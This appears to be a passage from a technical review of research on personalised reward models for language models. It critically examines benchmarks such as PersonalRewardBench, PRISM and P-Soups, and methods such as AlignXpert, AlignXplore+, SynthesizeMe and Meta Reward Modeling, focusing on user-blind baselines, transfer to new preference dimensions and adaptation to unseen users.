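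In the example that Ma and colleagues print, a reader can tell which answer responds to the question without knowing anything about the student who asked it. The student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?", and one of the criteria is communication with the supervisor. The preferred answer recommends an open conversation with the supervisor and suggests what to propose. The rejected answer suggests changing the focus of the research but doesn't address whether to tell the supervisor.

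Ma and colleagues tested most models without any information about the person. Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Other general models mostly scored between 60% and 75%. The reward models designed for personalisation mostly did worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, their highest score in any subject was 67.6%, and one stayed close to 50% in all three. However, these models had been trained on Chatbot Arena conversations and, without profiles, had nothing to personalise with. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the answers.

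If only personal taste separated the answers, models without user information should have scored about 50%. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher scores to a partial overlap between personal criteria and general quality, since many people want clear structure and practical advice. They argue that writing style is not the cause, because the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points when another model paraphrased all the answers. Yet a simple classifier given only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" identified the preferred answer 61–65% of the time, not far below some of the reward models. The preferred and rejected answers evidently differ in style, even if reward models do not depend on that difference.

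Ma and colleagues treat the remaining errors as a measure of truly personal preference. When they gave Gemini-3-Flash the criteria, it chose correctly 97.8–99.1% of the time, more than 20 points above the best score without user information. This oracle test shows that the labels are consistent, but not that closing the gap requires knowledge of the person, because the answers were written to follow those criteria. A better user-blind model might close part of the gap by judging more accurately which points a good answer should cover. Each question has only one person's criteria, so the data can't show how many other people would have chosen the same answer.

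Supplying information about the person helped only in some cases. When Ma and colleagues put people's past posts directly into the prompt, general reward models became less accurate, probably because they had never trained on such input. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first used the posts to predict the person's criteria. For the fine-tuned personalised models, adding a profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B but only 5 of 15 on Llama 3.2 3B. The most accurate of these models in every subject was a plain 3B reward model in the condition labelled "without profile". That label is confusing because Ma and colleagues' description of the training suggests that the model still received some context about the user.

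Ma and colleagues also asked whether a reward model that scores well on the benchmark helps a language model write better personalised answers. They tested six reward models in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, a small language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. In the other test, they used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model on the reward model's scores. A larger model then judged the answers against the person's criteria.

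The ranking of the six reward models on the benchmark correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N and 0.37 with their ranking in PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.14. These results are too weak to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. With only six models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The model ranked first on the benchmark also came first in both tests, but the model ranked last, with an accuracy of about 55%, came second in both.

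### Controls for a personalisation score

The most useful control is a user-blind model trained on the same data. Removing the persona from a personalised model at test time is easier but can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation, because the model has learned to rely on it. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, on a task where a model sorts news articles into 15 categories using articles from the same person's history.

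| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 79.4% |
| Other people's articles, chosen to match the person's in category and content | 78.4% |
| A similar person's | 75.8% |
| A random person's | 69.2% |
| None at test time | 74.5% |
| None in training or at test time | 77.1% |

A model given the history scores 2.3 points higher than one trained without histories. Hiding the history from the first model at test time lowers its score by 4.8 points, which overstates the benefit of the history.

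Another common control gives the model a different person's history, on the theory that accuracy should fall if the model is using information about the individual. On a news-sorting task, accuracy fell by 10.1 points with a random person's history, but most of this came from the change of subject. Lists of the articles' categories, without any text, reproduced 86% of the drop. With other people's articles that matched the person's own in category and content, the drop was 0.9 points. A fair swap therefore needs a persona whose history covers similar subjects. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by reversing a persona's preferences instead. News sorting involves no choice between answers, but the same problem could easily arise on PRISM, where a random participant has probably discussed different subjects.

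Benchmarks also need several people to judge the same pairs so that the user-blind ceiling can be calculated. Some of those people need to judge the pairs twice to show how far below 100% a perfect personalised model would score. Benchmarks should also report results for each user, since a good average can hide poor results for people with unusual tastes.

Win rates need an independent judge. Rezk and colleagues used reward models to guide a language model in writing titles for researchers' papers, then compared the results with the researchers' own titles. A user-blind reward model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time. But these titles shared barely more words with the researchers' own than the unguided ones did, and no more than titles guided by a personalised reward model whose pairwise accuracy was almost 20 points lower.

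An unusually high score may also come from a mistake in the data. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for LoRe, a personalised reward model, put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answer in each pair, so the model could identify it from the formatting alone. Correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%. A user-blind model trained on the same faulty data could have scored just as well, which would have shown that the result did not depend on the users.

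## Does training on some preference dimensions help with others?

A model that beats the user-blind ceiling may still have learned only the preferences it was trained on. Li and colleagues claim that training on AlignX's 90 preference dimensions also helps with new ones. They trained AlignXpert, a set of four language models, on those dimensions, using two methods and two amounts of data. They then tested the models on PRISM and P-Soups, whose dimensions they describe as new to the models. They report gains over the best untuned model of 9.83 points on PRISM and 32.25 points on P-Soups, but the two gains come from different AlignXpert models.

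### Two ways to use a persona

Both methods start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and train it with the DPO loss. In-context alignment (ICA) puts the persona in the prompt as text. For example, the prompt might contain four of a person's past choices followed by a new Reddit post, and the model must infer what the choices have in common and whether it matters for this post.

In preference-bridged alignment (PBA), Qwen2.5-14B first reads each item in the persona and marks each preference dimension as positive, negative or neutral. A program averages the marks and turns the non-neutral dimensions into a short description, such as "High Neuroticism, Detailed communication style". AlignXpert then receives the description and the post, but not the persona.

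If three of a person's four past choices favoured the more detailed reply and the fourth showed no difference, the average favours detail, so the description includes a detailed communication style. If two choices favoured a direct approach to conflict and two favoured compromise, the marks cancel out and the description doesn't mention conflict.

Li and colleagues write the method as

$$\pi(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, \mathcal{P}) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_1(z\mid\mathcal{P})}\left[\pi_2(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z)\right]$$

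where $\mathcal{P}$ is the persona, $x$ is the post, $z$ is the list of directions, and $y_w \succ y_l$ means that the person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The formula contains two assumptions. The list depends on the persona but not on the post, so a person's preferences have to be the same whatever they are asking about. Someone who wants brevity only while driving breaks this assumption. The choice between answers also depends on the persona only through the list, so the list has to capture everything that matters. A dislike of numbered lists would be lost, because none of the 90 dimensions records it.

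### What AlignXpert's accuracy measures

Language models give long answers low probabilities, because every extra word multiplies in another number below 1. Comparing the raw probabilities of two answers would therefore favour the shorter one. Li and colleagues correct for this by comparing each model with a reference model, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same input. A pair counts as correct if

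$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,\mathcal{P})}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,\mathcal{P})} > \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,\mathcal{P})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,\mathcal{P})}$$

Each side of the comparison is a log-probability margin, which is positive when a model assigns the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer. A pair counts as correct when AlignXpert's margin is higher than the reference model's, regardless of which answer AlignXpert makes more probable. For example, the pair is correct if the margin rises from −40 in the reference model to −35 in AlignXpert, and wrong if it falls from +10 to +6.

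For AlignXpert, accuracy therefore measures whether training moved the model towards the person's choice. For an untuned model such as Mistral-7B, it measures whether Mistral favours the person's choice more than Llama 3.1 does, which compares two unrelated models. Llama 3.1 cannot be scored because its margin always equals the reference margin, so the accuracy results lack the most natural baseline, the model before any training.

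### Accuracy on the four benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained each method once on a random 7% of AlignX (91,918 pairs) and once on all of it. On UF-P-4, PRISM and P-Soups, the persona consists only of past choices. Some cases in the AlignX test set also include past comments and a written description, so the table gives AlignX results for past choices alone and for the full persona.

| Model | UF-P-4 | PRISM | P-Soups | AlignX, past choices | AlignX, full persona |
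|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.91% | 44.38% | 49.44% | 50.11% | 48.84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.39% | 58.22% | 34.56% | 50.00% | 51.04% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.38% | 66.86% | 40.12% | 48.14% | 47.41% |
| ICA, 7% of data | 61.22% | 76.69% | 76.54% | 53.07% | 70.88% |
| PBA, 7% of data | 54.90% | 52.43% | 76.59% | 57.16% | 64.75% |
| ICA, all data | 63.01% | 68.17% | 63.33% | 58.48% | 75.19% |
| PBA, all data | 53.09% | 55.86% | 81.69% | 59.66% | 71.10% |

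ICA with 7% of the data beats Mistral by 9.83 points on PRISM, and PBA with all the data beats Llama-3-8B by 32.25 points on P-Soups. No single model achieves both gains in full. ICA with 7% of the data is the best compromise, since it keeps the full gain on PRISM and beats Llama-3-8B by 27 points on P-Soups.

Training on all the data made ICA better on the AlignX test set and UF-P-4 but worse on the two benchmarks meant to measure transfer, by 8.5 points on PRISM and 13.2 on P-Soups. That left it 1.3 points ahead of Mistral on PRISM, which is within the margin of error for 868 test pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that ICA overfits to patterns specific to AlignX, and that PBA transfers better because it separates preferences from the text that reveals them.

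The P-Soups results fit that explanation, but the PRISM results do not. PBA improved slightly on PRISM with more data but still scored 11 points below Mistral, which had no training in personalisation. Mistral made little use of personas on AlignX, where it scored about 50%. Its 67% on PRISM probably reflects qualities that most participants liked. Reward models given no information about the user similarly reach about 64% on other versions of PRISM.

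ICA may score high on PRISM because it recognises replies it has already been shown, rather than because of transfer. For each test pair, the persona contains all of the participant's other pairs. If the benchmark kept more than one pair per opening message, the persona could include replies from the test pair. A model given the participant's preference for reply A over reply C could then favour A over B by recognising A. ICA could do this because its input includes the text of past replies, whereas PBA gets only a short description. This is a guess, but it would explain why PBA trailed ICA by more on PRISM than on any other benchmark. Taking the persona from a participant's other conversations would test it.

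All four versions of AlignXpert also scored 5 to 23 points higher on P-Soups than on the AlignX cases with the same kind of persona. If P-Soups tested unfamiliar dimensions, it should have been harder. It is probably easier because each simulated user has one strong, consistent preference, while a persona in AlignX combines comments from many Reddit users. A high score on P-Soups is therefore weak evidence of transfer unless it is compared with the score of a model that wasn't trained on other dimensions.

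### GPT-4 preferred the less accurate model on PRISM

Li and colleagues also had the versions of the models trained on 7% of the data write answers to 400 prompts from each benchmark. GPT-4 read the persona and then chose between the answers. On PRISM, PBA won 71.6% of its comparisons with ICA, even though ICA's accuracy was 24 points higher. ICA won between 57% and 61% of the comparisons on each of the other three benchmarks, including P-Soups, where the two had almost identical accuracy.

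The result on PRISM is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 400, so GPT-4 must have picked a winner in fewer than 400 comparisons, probably because some were ties. But a figure of 71.62% requires at least 74 comparisons with a winner, and even a 53–21 split would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good.

A model could recognise a participant's favourite reply through a shortcut that doesn't help it write a new one. GPT-4 might also prefer PBA's answers for reasons unrelated to the participant. Both AlignXpert models beat the original Llama 3.1 on all four benchmarks, though PBA won only narrowly on AlignX (51.8%) and UF-P-4 (52.4%). AlignX is the benchmark closest to PBA's training data, yet PBA's largest win over Llama was on PRISM (68.9%).

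### Were the dimensions new?

Li and colleagues call PRISM out-of-distribution, which implies that none of its preference dimensions overlap with the training data. But they also list those dimensions as unknown, so they cannot know that there is no overlap. If most of PRISM's pairs reflect universal values such as friendliness and empathy, as their footnote suggests, then PRISM overlaps heavily with AlignX, which covers helpfulness, agreeableness and the need to care for others.

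Li and colleagues describe all three known P-Soups dimensions as outside their list of 90, but each closely resembles dimensions that appear in the training data under different names.

| P-Soups dimension | Related dimensions in AlignX |
|---|---|
| Expertise: simple enough for a child, or only for specialists | complexity of the answer |
| Informativeness: concise, or with no background missing | concise or detailed communication; verbosity |
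| Style: friendly and funny, or unfriendly | agreeableness; humour; need for affiliation |

Of the dataset's 1.3 million pairs, only 636 from HelpSteer2, an existing alignment dataset, are labelled for verbosity and another 33 for complexity. But the Reddit pairs also cover both dimensions, because Qwen2.5-14B rated every comment on all 90 dimensions.

The related dimensions are not identical. One of Jang and colleagues' test prompts is "Explain sarcoidosis to me", about an inflammatory disease. An answer for specialists could be short, and an answer for a child could be long and full of comparisons. But the specialist's answer would nearly always be more complex, so a model that had learned to choose answers for people who like complexity would usually choose correctly for the expert user.

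PBA's results are the best evidence that the dimensions overlap. PBA scored 81.69% on P-Soups, the highest result on that benchmark, although it describes a person's preferences only as directions on the dimensions in its list. If the list had nothing like expertise or informativeness, the description would contain no useful information about a P-Soups user, and PBA should have scored no better than a user-blind model. Unless Li and colleagues added the P-Soups dimensions to the list for this test, the description must have expressed them through related dimensions from training. In that case, PBA's success shows that 90 dimensions are enough to describe three more, which is useful but is not transfer to something new.

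*PAD* (2024), a method that steers a model while it is writing, also presents its average win rate of 84% on P-Soups as generalisation to unseen preferences. The same doubt applies to any model whose training covered length, complexity or tone under other names. These qualities are among the most common in alignment data, so most models will have trained on at least one.

The disagreement is partly about what "unseen" means. A dimension can be unseen because it is not on the training list or, more strictly, because nothing on the list predicts people's choices along it. Only the stricter meaning supports the claim that a model has learned to personalise in general. Researchers could test whether the P-Soups dimensions meet it by measuring how the two answers in each P-Soups pair differ on all 90 AlignX dimensions. If those differences predicted which answer each simulated user preferred,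 the P-Soups dimensions would not be unseen in the stricter sense.

### Humour and pragmatism

Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment on two more dimensions, humour (witty or serious) and pragmatism (practical or theoretical). They collected 6,355 training cases and 1,000 test cases, then trained three models on the new cases and compared them.

| Starting model | Method used on the new dimensions | Accuracy |
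|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ICA | 51.82% |
| AlignXpert (ICA) | ICA | 53.55% |
| AlignXpert (PBA) | PBA | 53.73% |

All three models were trained on humour and pragmatism before the test, so these dimensions were not new to them. The experiment tests whether earlier training on AlignX makes it easier to learn new preferences, but it does not show how a model handles preferences it has not been trained on. Jang and colleagues' test of added styles has the same limitation, since they trained a new model for each style.

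Humour may not have been new either, because it is one of the 43 interest tags in AlignX. Personas in the training data could already include a like or dislike of humour. Pragmatism has no obvious counterpart in AlignX, but the results combine the two dimensions, so the small gain could have come entirely from humour.

Li and colleagues report that the gains of 1.7 and 1.9 points are both statistically significant (p < 0.05). If the models' errors were independent, a gap as large as 1.9 points on 1,000 cases would arise by chance about 40% of the time. A test that compares the models case by case can detect smaller gaps, but this gap would be significant only if the two models agreed on more than 90% of the cases. The PBA comparison also changes both the starting model and the method, because Li and colleagues did not train the original Llama with PBA.

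Even if the gains are real, none of the models learned much. After more than 6,000 examples, the best model was right in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When accuracy is this close to chance, any benefit from earlier training is hard to detect.

### Reversing the preferences

Li and colleagues tested whether AlignXpert responds to the persona at all by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, both in the past choices and in the test pair. A person who had always chosen the simpler answer now appears always to have chosen the more technical one, and the correct test answer changes to match.

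A model that ignores the persona ranks the two answers the same way before and after the reversal, so every pair it got right becomes wrong, and vice versa. If it scored 35% before, it scores 65% after, and the two accuracies add up to 100. A model that always followed the persona would score 100% both times, for a sum of 200. The table gives the results for the versions of AlignXpert trained on 7% of the data.

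| Model | P-Soups, original | P-Soups, reversed | Sum | AlignX, original | AlignX, reversed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49.4% | 47.5% | 97 | 50.1% | 49.4% | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.6% | 64.3% | 99 | 50.0% | 49.6% | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 55.6% | 96 | 48.1% | 51.6% | 100 |
| AlignXpert (ICA) | 76.5% | 79.5% | 156 | 53.1% | 52.3% | 105 |
| AlignXpert (PBA) | 76.6% | 73.0% | 150 | 57.2% | 57.2% | 114 |

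The untuned models behave almost exactly as if the persona were not there. Qwen's accuracy rose from 34.6% before the reversal to 64.3% after it, but this is about what it would score by making the same choices both times, so the higher figure is not evidence of personalisation. AlignXpert clearly uses the persona on P-Soups, and its reversal result is much better evidence of personalisation than its accuracy alone.

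A sum near 100 can also come from a model that reacts to the persona but is as likely to move in the wrong direction as the right one. Li and colleagues therefore report how often each model changed its ranking to match the reversed persona. If that figure is a share of all pairs, readers can combine it with the two accuracies to work out what happened to the other pairs.

| Model and benchmark | Right both times | Same ranking both times | Wrong both times |
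|---|---|---|---|
| ICA, P-Soups | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| PBA, P-Soups | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| ICA, AlignX | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| PBA, AlignX | 51% | 12% | 37% |

On AlignX, PBA changed its ranking for 88% of pairs, so its rankings depended heavily on the description of the user. But it was wrong both times for 37% of pairs, which means the description often indicated the wrong preference. Four past choices were usually enough to identify a P-Soups user's preference, but often not enough to identify an AlignX persona's.

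Qwen's score of 34.6% also implies that, in the version of P-Soups Li and colleagues used, at least some pairs of answers were judged by only one of two opposed users. If both users had judged every pair, a model that ignored the persona would have scored about 50%, and Qwen largely ignored it. Dong and colleagues' pooled model scored 49%, which suggests that opposed users did judge the same pairs, so the two teams may have built their tests differently.

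A scorer that always ranked the answers in the opposite order to Qwen would be right about 65% of the time on this version of P-Soups without any information about the user. AlignXpert trained on all the data with ICA scored 63.33%, so that score alone is no evidence of personalisation. With PBA it scored 81.69%, well above 65%, though a better scorer that also ignores the user might come closer. Reversal results for the models trained on all the data would have settled whether their scores reflect personalisation, but Li and colleagues did not publish them.

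### AlignXplore+ and preferences written out in words

An overlapping team later replaced PBA's list of directions with free text. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model called AlignXplore+ to read a person's history and write a summary of their preferences. A separate model uses the summary to choose between two answers. Unlike PBA's list, a summary can mention preferences that did not appear in training, so the method should have a better chance of transferring to new dimensions.

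AlignXplore+ is Qwen3-8B trained in two stages. In the first, it learns to imitate summaries written by other models. A model is given the early part of a person's history and the options in a later choice, but not which option the person picked, and writes down the preferences that seem relevant. The researchers keep a summary only if another model can use it to predict the choice correctly, then merge the successful summaries into one. The second stage is reinforcement learning, where the reward increases with the probability that the model reading its summary assigns to the person's actual choice. The training data come from AlignX, Amazon book purchases and clicks on news articles.

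The baseline for transfer is the same Qwen3-8B before this training, writing its own summaries. In the table, the untrained Qwen3-8B reads every summary and makes the choice.

| Who wrote the summary | AlignX | Informativeness | Style | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the reader sees the raw history | 59.6% | 46.8% | 42.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 62.7% | 75.1% | 87.5% | 83.5% |
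| AlignXplore+ | 75.0% | 78.1% | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.0% | 56.1% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| AlignXplore, an earlier version | 66.6% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 65.9% | 72.6% | 85.7% | 82.3% |

Training raised accuracy by 12 points on AlignX, whose dimensions were in the training data. On the three P-Soups dimensions, accuracy changed by +3, −1 and −1 points. With about 600 test cases per dimension, none of these changes is clearly different from zero. When the models updated a summary in stages instead of reading the whole history at once, AlignXplore+ scored about 2 points higher than untrained Qwen3-8B on informativeness, but 5 points lower on style and 4 lower on expertise.

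Liu, Guan and colleagues emphasise the 3-point rise in the average over nine benchmarks, but nearly half of that rise came from one benchmark, AlignX. Other benchmarks outside the training data improved a little, by 0.7 points on film recommendations, 2.4 on HiCUPID (which tests personalised replies) and 3.7 on PersonaMem.

The earlier AlignXplore looks much more successful at transfer. It was probably trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the other model of similar size in the table. If so, training raised its accuracy by 13 points on AlignX, 20 on informativeness, 12 on style and 7 on expertise. It still did worse than untrained Qwen3-8B on style and expertise. A likely explanation is that the weaker model was bad at writing useful summaries of any kind and learned to do so from training on AlignX, while Qwen3-8B already could and so had little to gain. Training on some dimensions can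 thus help with others by improving a general skill that the model lacks.

P-Soups has become a poor test of transfer because models already do well on it without personalised training. Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, identifies the preferred answer in 75–88% of cases without such training, and DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times larger, does no better. Both do much worse on AlignX, where the labels follow from similarities between Reddit comments that a person might not think of as preferences.

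Liu, Guan and colleagues also tested whether a summary written for one task helps with another. No real person appears in both AlignX and the news data, so they combined existing datasets to simulate people with a history in both. A summary based on AlignX choices predicted which news articles someone would click with 74.9% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for summaries from untrained Qwen3-8B. A summary based on news clicks predicted AlignX choices with only 51.1% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, compared with 50.4% for untrained Qwen3-8B.

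They suggest that clicks on news articles are too coarse to reveal the preferences that matter in conversation. The result also fits the idea that transfer depends on overlapping dimensions. AlignX's many interest dimensions include sport, and an interest in sport helps predict who will click on a football story, but those clicks don't show whether someone prefers blunt or gentle replies.

The summaries transferred well between the models that read them. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, replaced Qwen3-8B as the reader, AlignXplore+'s summaries gave 69.9% accuracy on AlignX, compared with 52.2% for summaries from untrained Qwen3-8B. The lead was only 2 points on P-Soups and PersonaMem, the response-selection benchmarks outside the training data. Changing the reading model doesn't change which preferences the summary has to describe, so this is a different kind of transfer from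 the one Li and colleagues claimed.

### Inferring a preference and acting on it

A personalised model can fail by inferring someone's preferences incorrectly, or by choosing or writing the wrong answer even when it has the correct preferences. Li and colleagues conclude that inferring preferences is the main bottleneck. When they gave PBA the correct preference directions instead of ones inferred from the persona, its accuracy on the AlignX test set rose from 71.1% to 91.4%.

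That figure overstates what better inference could achieve. The "correct" directions come from comparing the preferred and rejected comments in the test pair itself. If the preferred comment is more anxious and less agreeable, the model is given the information that this person likes anxious, disagreeable comments. Even complete information about the person's past could not guarantee such an exact match with their next choice. The experiment shows that AlignXpert can nearly always pick the right comment when given the ways the two differ and the person's preferred directions, so its ability to act on a preference is not what limits its performance on AlignX.

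The results differ on UF-P-4, where the correct direction is the value that the simulated user cares about, such as honesty. Giving PBA this value raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 64.0%, so it was still wrong about more than a third of the pairs. Better inference of the user's value could not fix these errors alone, because recognising which of two answers is more honest is hard for a small model, and some of GPT-4's labels may be wrong.

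On P-Soups, the largest improvement came from separating two steps, inferring the user's preference and applying it. Qwen3-8B scored between 38% and 47% when it read the raw history and chose immediately, and between 75% and 88% when it first reasoned about the history, wrote a summary, and used that summary to choose. The model and the information about the user were the same in both cases, but the model could apply the preference fairly easily once it was in words.

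The summaries depend on good evidence, however. When Liu, Guan and colleagues removed the rejected answers from people's histories, AlignXplore+'s average on P-Soups and PersonaMem fell from 76% to 65%. Someone who liked a detailed answer might have wanted detail, or might have liked it only because it was correct, and the answers they rejected help to show which. More evidence of the same kind helps less. With 16 past choices instead of four, PBA's accuracy on AlignX rose only from 57.2% to 59.3%.

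In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use one objective to train both a model that summarises the user and a model that answers with the help of that summary. They show that the loss splits into two parts: how much the summary reveals about the user's choices, and how far the answering model falls short of making the best use of it. Reinforcement learning rewards the summary writer when its summary helps the other model tell the preferred answer from the rejected one. Summaries from the trained writer generally led to better answers than those from an untrained one, even when the answering model stayed fixed, so better inference about the user was enough to improve the answers in those cases. The trained writer's summaries were also up to ten times shorter than the original information about the user, although the objective did not reward brevity.

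Shorter descriptions can also help by leaving out details that are irrelevant to the task. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete profile of each user and rewrites it for the task at hand, keeping only what seems relevant. In the paper's example, a user asks about an old college injury, and GPT-5 gives a worse answer because the full profile also mentions a "community-oriented approach" to life. Across 13 tasks and three models, the rewritten profiles were less than a quarter as long as the originals and raised scores by 3.8 points on average.

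The rewriting added almost no information about the user. In a check on one of the benchmarks, the original profiles supported 97.5% of the statements in the rewritten ones. The original profiles therefore contained enough information, but the models failed to use it well. Some of the gain may have come from advice about the task itself, because the rewriting rules were based on 20 solved examples of each task. But the result still shows that a complete and accurate profile is not enough. PBA makes this problem harder to avoid because it treats preferences as independent of the question, so its description of a person is the same whether they ask about an injury, a tax return or a holiday.

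## Does performance carry over to people the model has not seen?

A service with millions of users cannot train a model on each of them in advance, so the model has to adapt to a new person from that person's first few choices. Because a user-blind model can also do well on new people, as Ouyang and colleagues' reward models did, the useful measure is how much those few choices improve accuracy.

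### Three ways to learn a new person's tastes

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes a person's tastes in words. Given a message and two replies from the person's history, a language model predicts which reply they preferred and explains why. SynthesizeMe discards the explanations for wrong predictions. It does this for ten random subsets of the history and keeps the explanations that best predict some of the person's other choices. The language model condenses these into a short persona, then uses the persona to search the history for the past choices that work best as examples. The persona and examples go into the prompt of whichever model judges new pairs.

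Checking against other choices helps rule out wrong explanations, but with only 5 to 15 pairs per person, some can still pass by chance.

SynthesizeMe tests how specific its personas are to each participant. GPT-4o-mini compared each PRISM persona with what the participant had written about the AI they wanted. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the personas, GPT-4o-mini found a strong match in 56% of cases, compared with 46–47% when the persona belonged to a randomly chosen participant. Much of a typical persona therefore seems to describe what most people want.

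PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, uses numbers instead of words. It gives person $i$ the reward

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x,y)$$

for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The $J$ base functions $\phi^j$ each score the answer in a different way and are the same for everyone. The weight $\lambda_i^j$ is how much person $i$ cares about the $j$-th score. Suppose there are two base functions, which happen to measure detail and warmth, and a person's weights on them are 2 and −1. An answer that scores 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for warmth gets a reward of 1.6, and one that scores 0.3 and 0.8 gets −0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the difference of 1.8 gives the detailed answer an 86% chance of being preferred.

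PReF learns the base functions from its training users and estimates only the weights for a new person. Each question asks that person to choose between two answers, and PReF picks the pair whose comparison is most uncertain given its current estimate of the weights. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Several sets of weights may fit a few choices about equally well, so *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a probability distribution over each user's weights instead of a single estimate.

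On the version of PRISM that GPT-4o relabelled, PReF's answers after five choices beat unpersonalised answers in 76.7% of comparisons. Answers written with the participant's own instructions in the prompt beat them in 61.9%. In this simulation, five choices improved the answers more than the person's description of what they wanted, though the two methods also steer the model's writing in different ways.

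Meta Reward Modeling, from *One Adapts to Any*, uses the same weighted sum but also learns where the weights should start. With no choices to go on, PReF's estimate of a new person's weights is zero, so every answer gets the same score. Meta Reward Modeling starts everyone from shared weights $w_0$ and moves them by one or a few small steps:

$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla_{w_0} \mathcal{L}(w_0; \mathcal{D}_u)$$

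Here $\mathcal{D}_u$ is the new person's choices, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on those choices, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the observed choices more probable.

Training simulates this adaptation on people whose later choices are already known. For each training user, the method takes one step using 10% of their choices, then measures the loss on the other 90%. It then adjusts the starting weights and the base functions to lower that loss. Users whose choices the model still predicts badly count for more in this adjustment, which keeps the model from serving only typical users.

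### What PersonalRewardBench tests

PersonalRewardBench tests such methods on real people from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The filters that reduced PRISM to 723 people cut Chatbot Arena much further, from the 13,383 users in its released data to 131, or about 1%. Those 131 users have 1,338 preference pairs between them. When the users are split between training, validation and testing, 89 are in the test set, compared with 378 for PRISM.

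The new people in the Chatbot Arena part therefore come from a small group who voted at least five times on contestable questions, so results for them are weak evidence about someone who uses a chatbot once or twice.

The filters also affect which methods score well. The last filter removed pairs on which five language-model judges agreed, so a similar judge is almost bound to score close to 50%, with or without a persona. A reward model trained on people's choices does not have this disadvantage. The table compares SynthesizeMe's results on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, with 95% intervals, for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

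| Method | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no user information | 53.7 ± 4.1% | 56.7 ± 4.1% | 52.8 ± 1.2% | 54.4 ± 1.2% |
| Judge with persona and examples | 61.6 ± 4.0% | 62.0 ± 4.0% | 55.2 ± 1.3% | 57.0 ± 1.3% |
| User-blind reward model | 68.3 ± 5.5% | 71.5 ± 5.1% | 64.3 ± 1.7% | 63.5 ± 1.7% |
| Reward model with persona | 67.3 ± 5.5% | 72.2 ± 5.3% | 63.1 ± 1.7% | 64.0 ± 1.7% |

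Personas and examples raised the judges' accuracy by 5 to 8 points on Chatbot Arena and about 2.5 points on PRISM. Personas made no clear difference to the reward models, whose accuracy changed by −1.2 to +0.7 points. The width of the intervals implies that Chatbot Arena had only about 300 test pairs, so the 0.7-point gain there means about two more pairs were predicted correctly.

The user-blind reward model had another advantage because it trained on everything except the test pairs. Its training data included the test users' own earlier choices, though without labels identifying them, so these people were not fully unseen. *PEBS* (2026) avoids this overlap. Its user-blind model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1,113 PRISM participants and scored 64.0% on 5,402 pairs from 278 others. This is almost the same accuracy as the first model's, although on a different selection of pairs.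 A version with half a billion parameters scored about 3 points lower, so increasing the size of the user-blind model improved accuracy more than most personalised methods have on PRISM.

### Seen and unseen PRISM participants

*One Adapts to Any* compares a model's accuracy on people whose data it was trained on with its accuracy on people it has not seen. It uses 1,287 PRISM participants, with about six conversations each, and treats half of the participants as unseen. Half of each unseen person's data is available for adapting the model, and the other half is for testing. *LoRe* (2025) introduced a similar split and reports fewer than four examples per person. The table shows average accuracy over 20 random splits.

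| Method | Seen people | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, not trained on PRISM | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| User-blind model trained on PRISM | 64.3% | 64.2% |
| LoRe, another weighted mix of shared functions | 63.0% | 63.1% |
| SynthesizeMe, judge | 63.9% | 63.4% |
| SynthesizeMe, reward model | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 65.2% |

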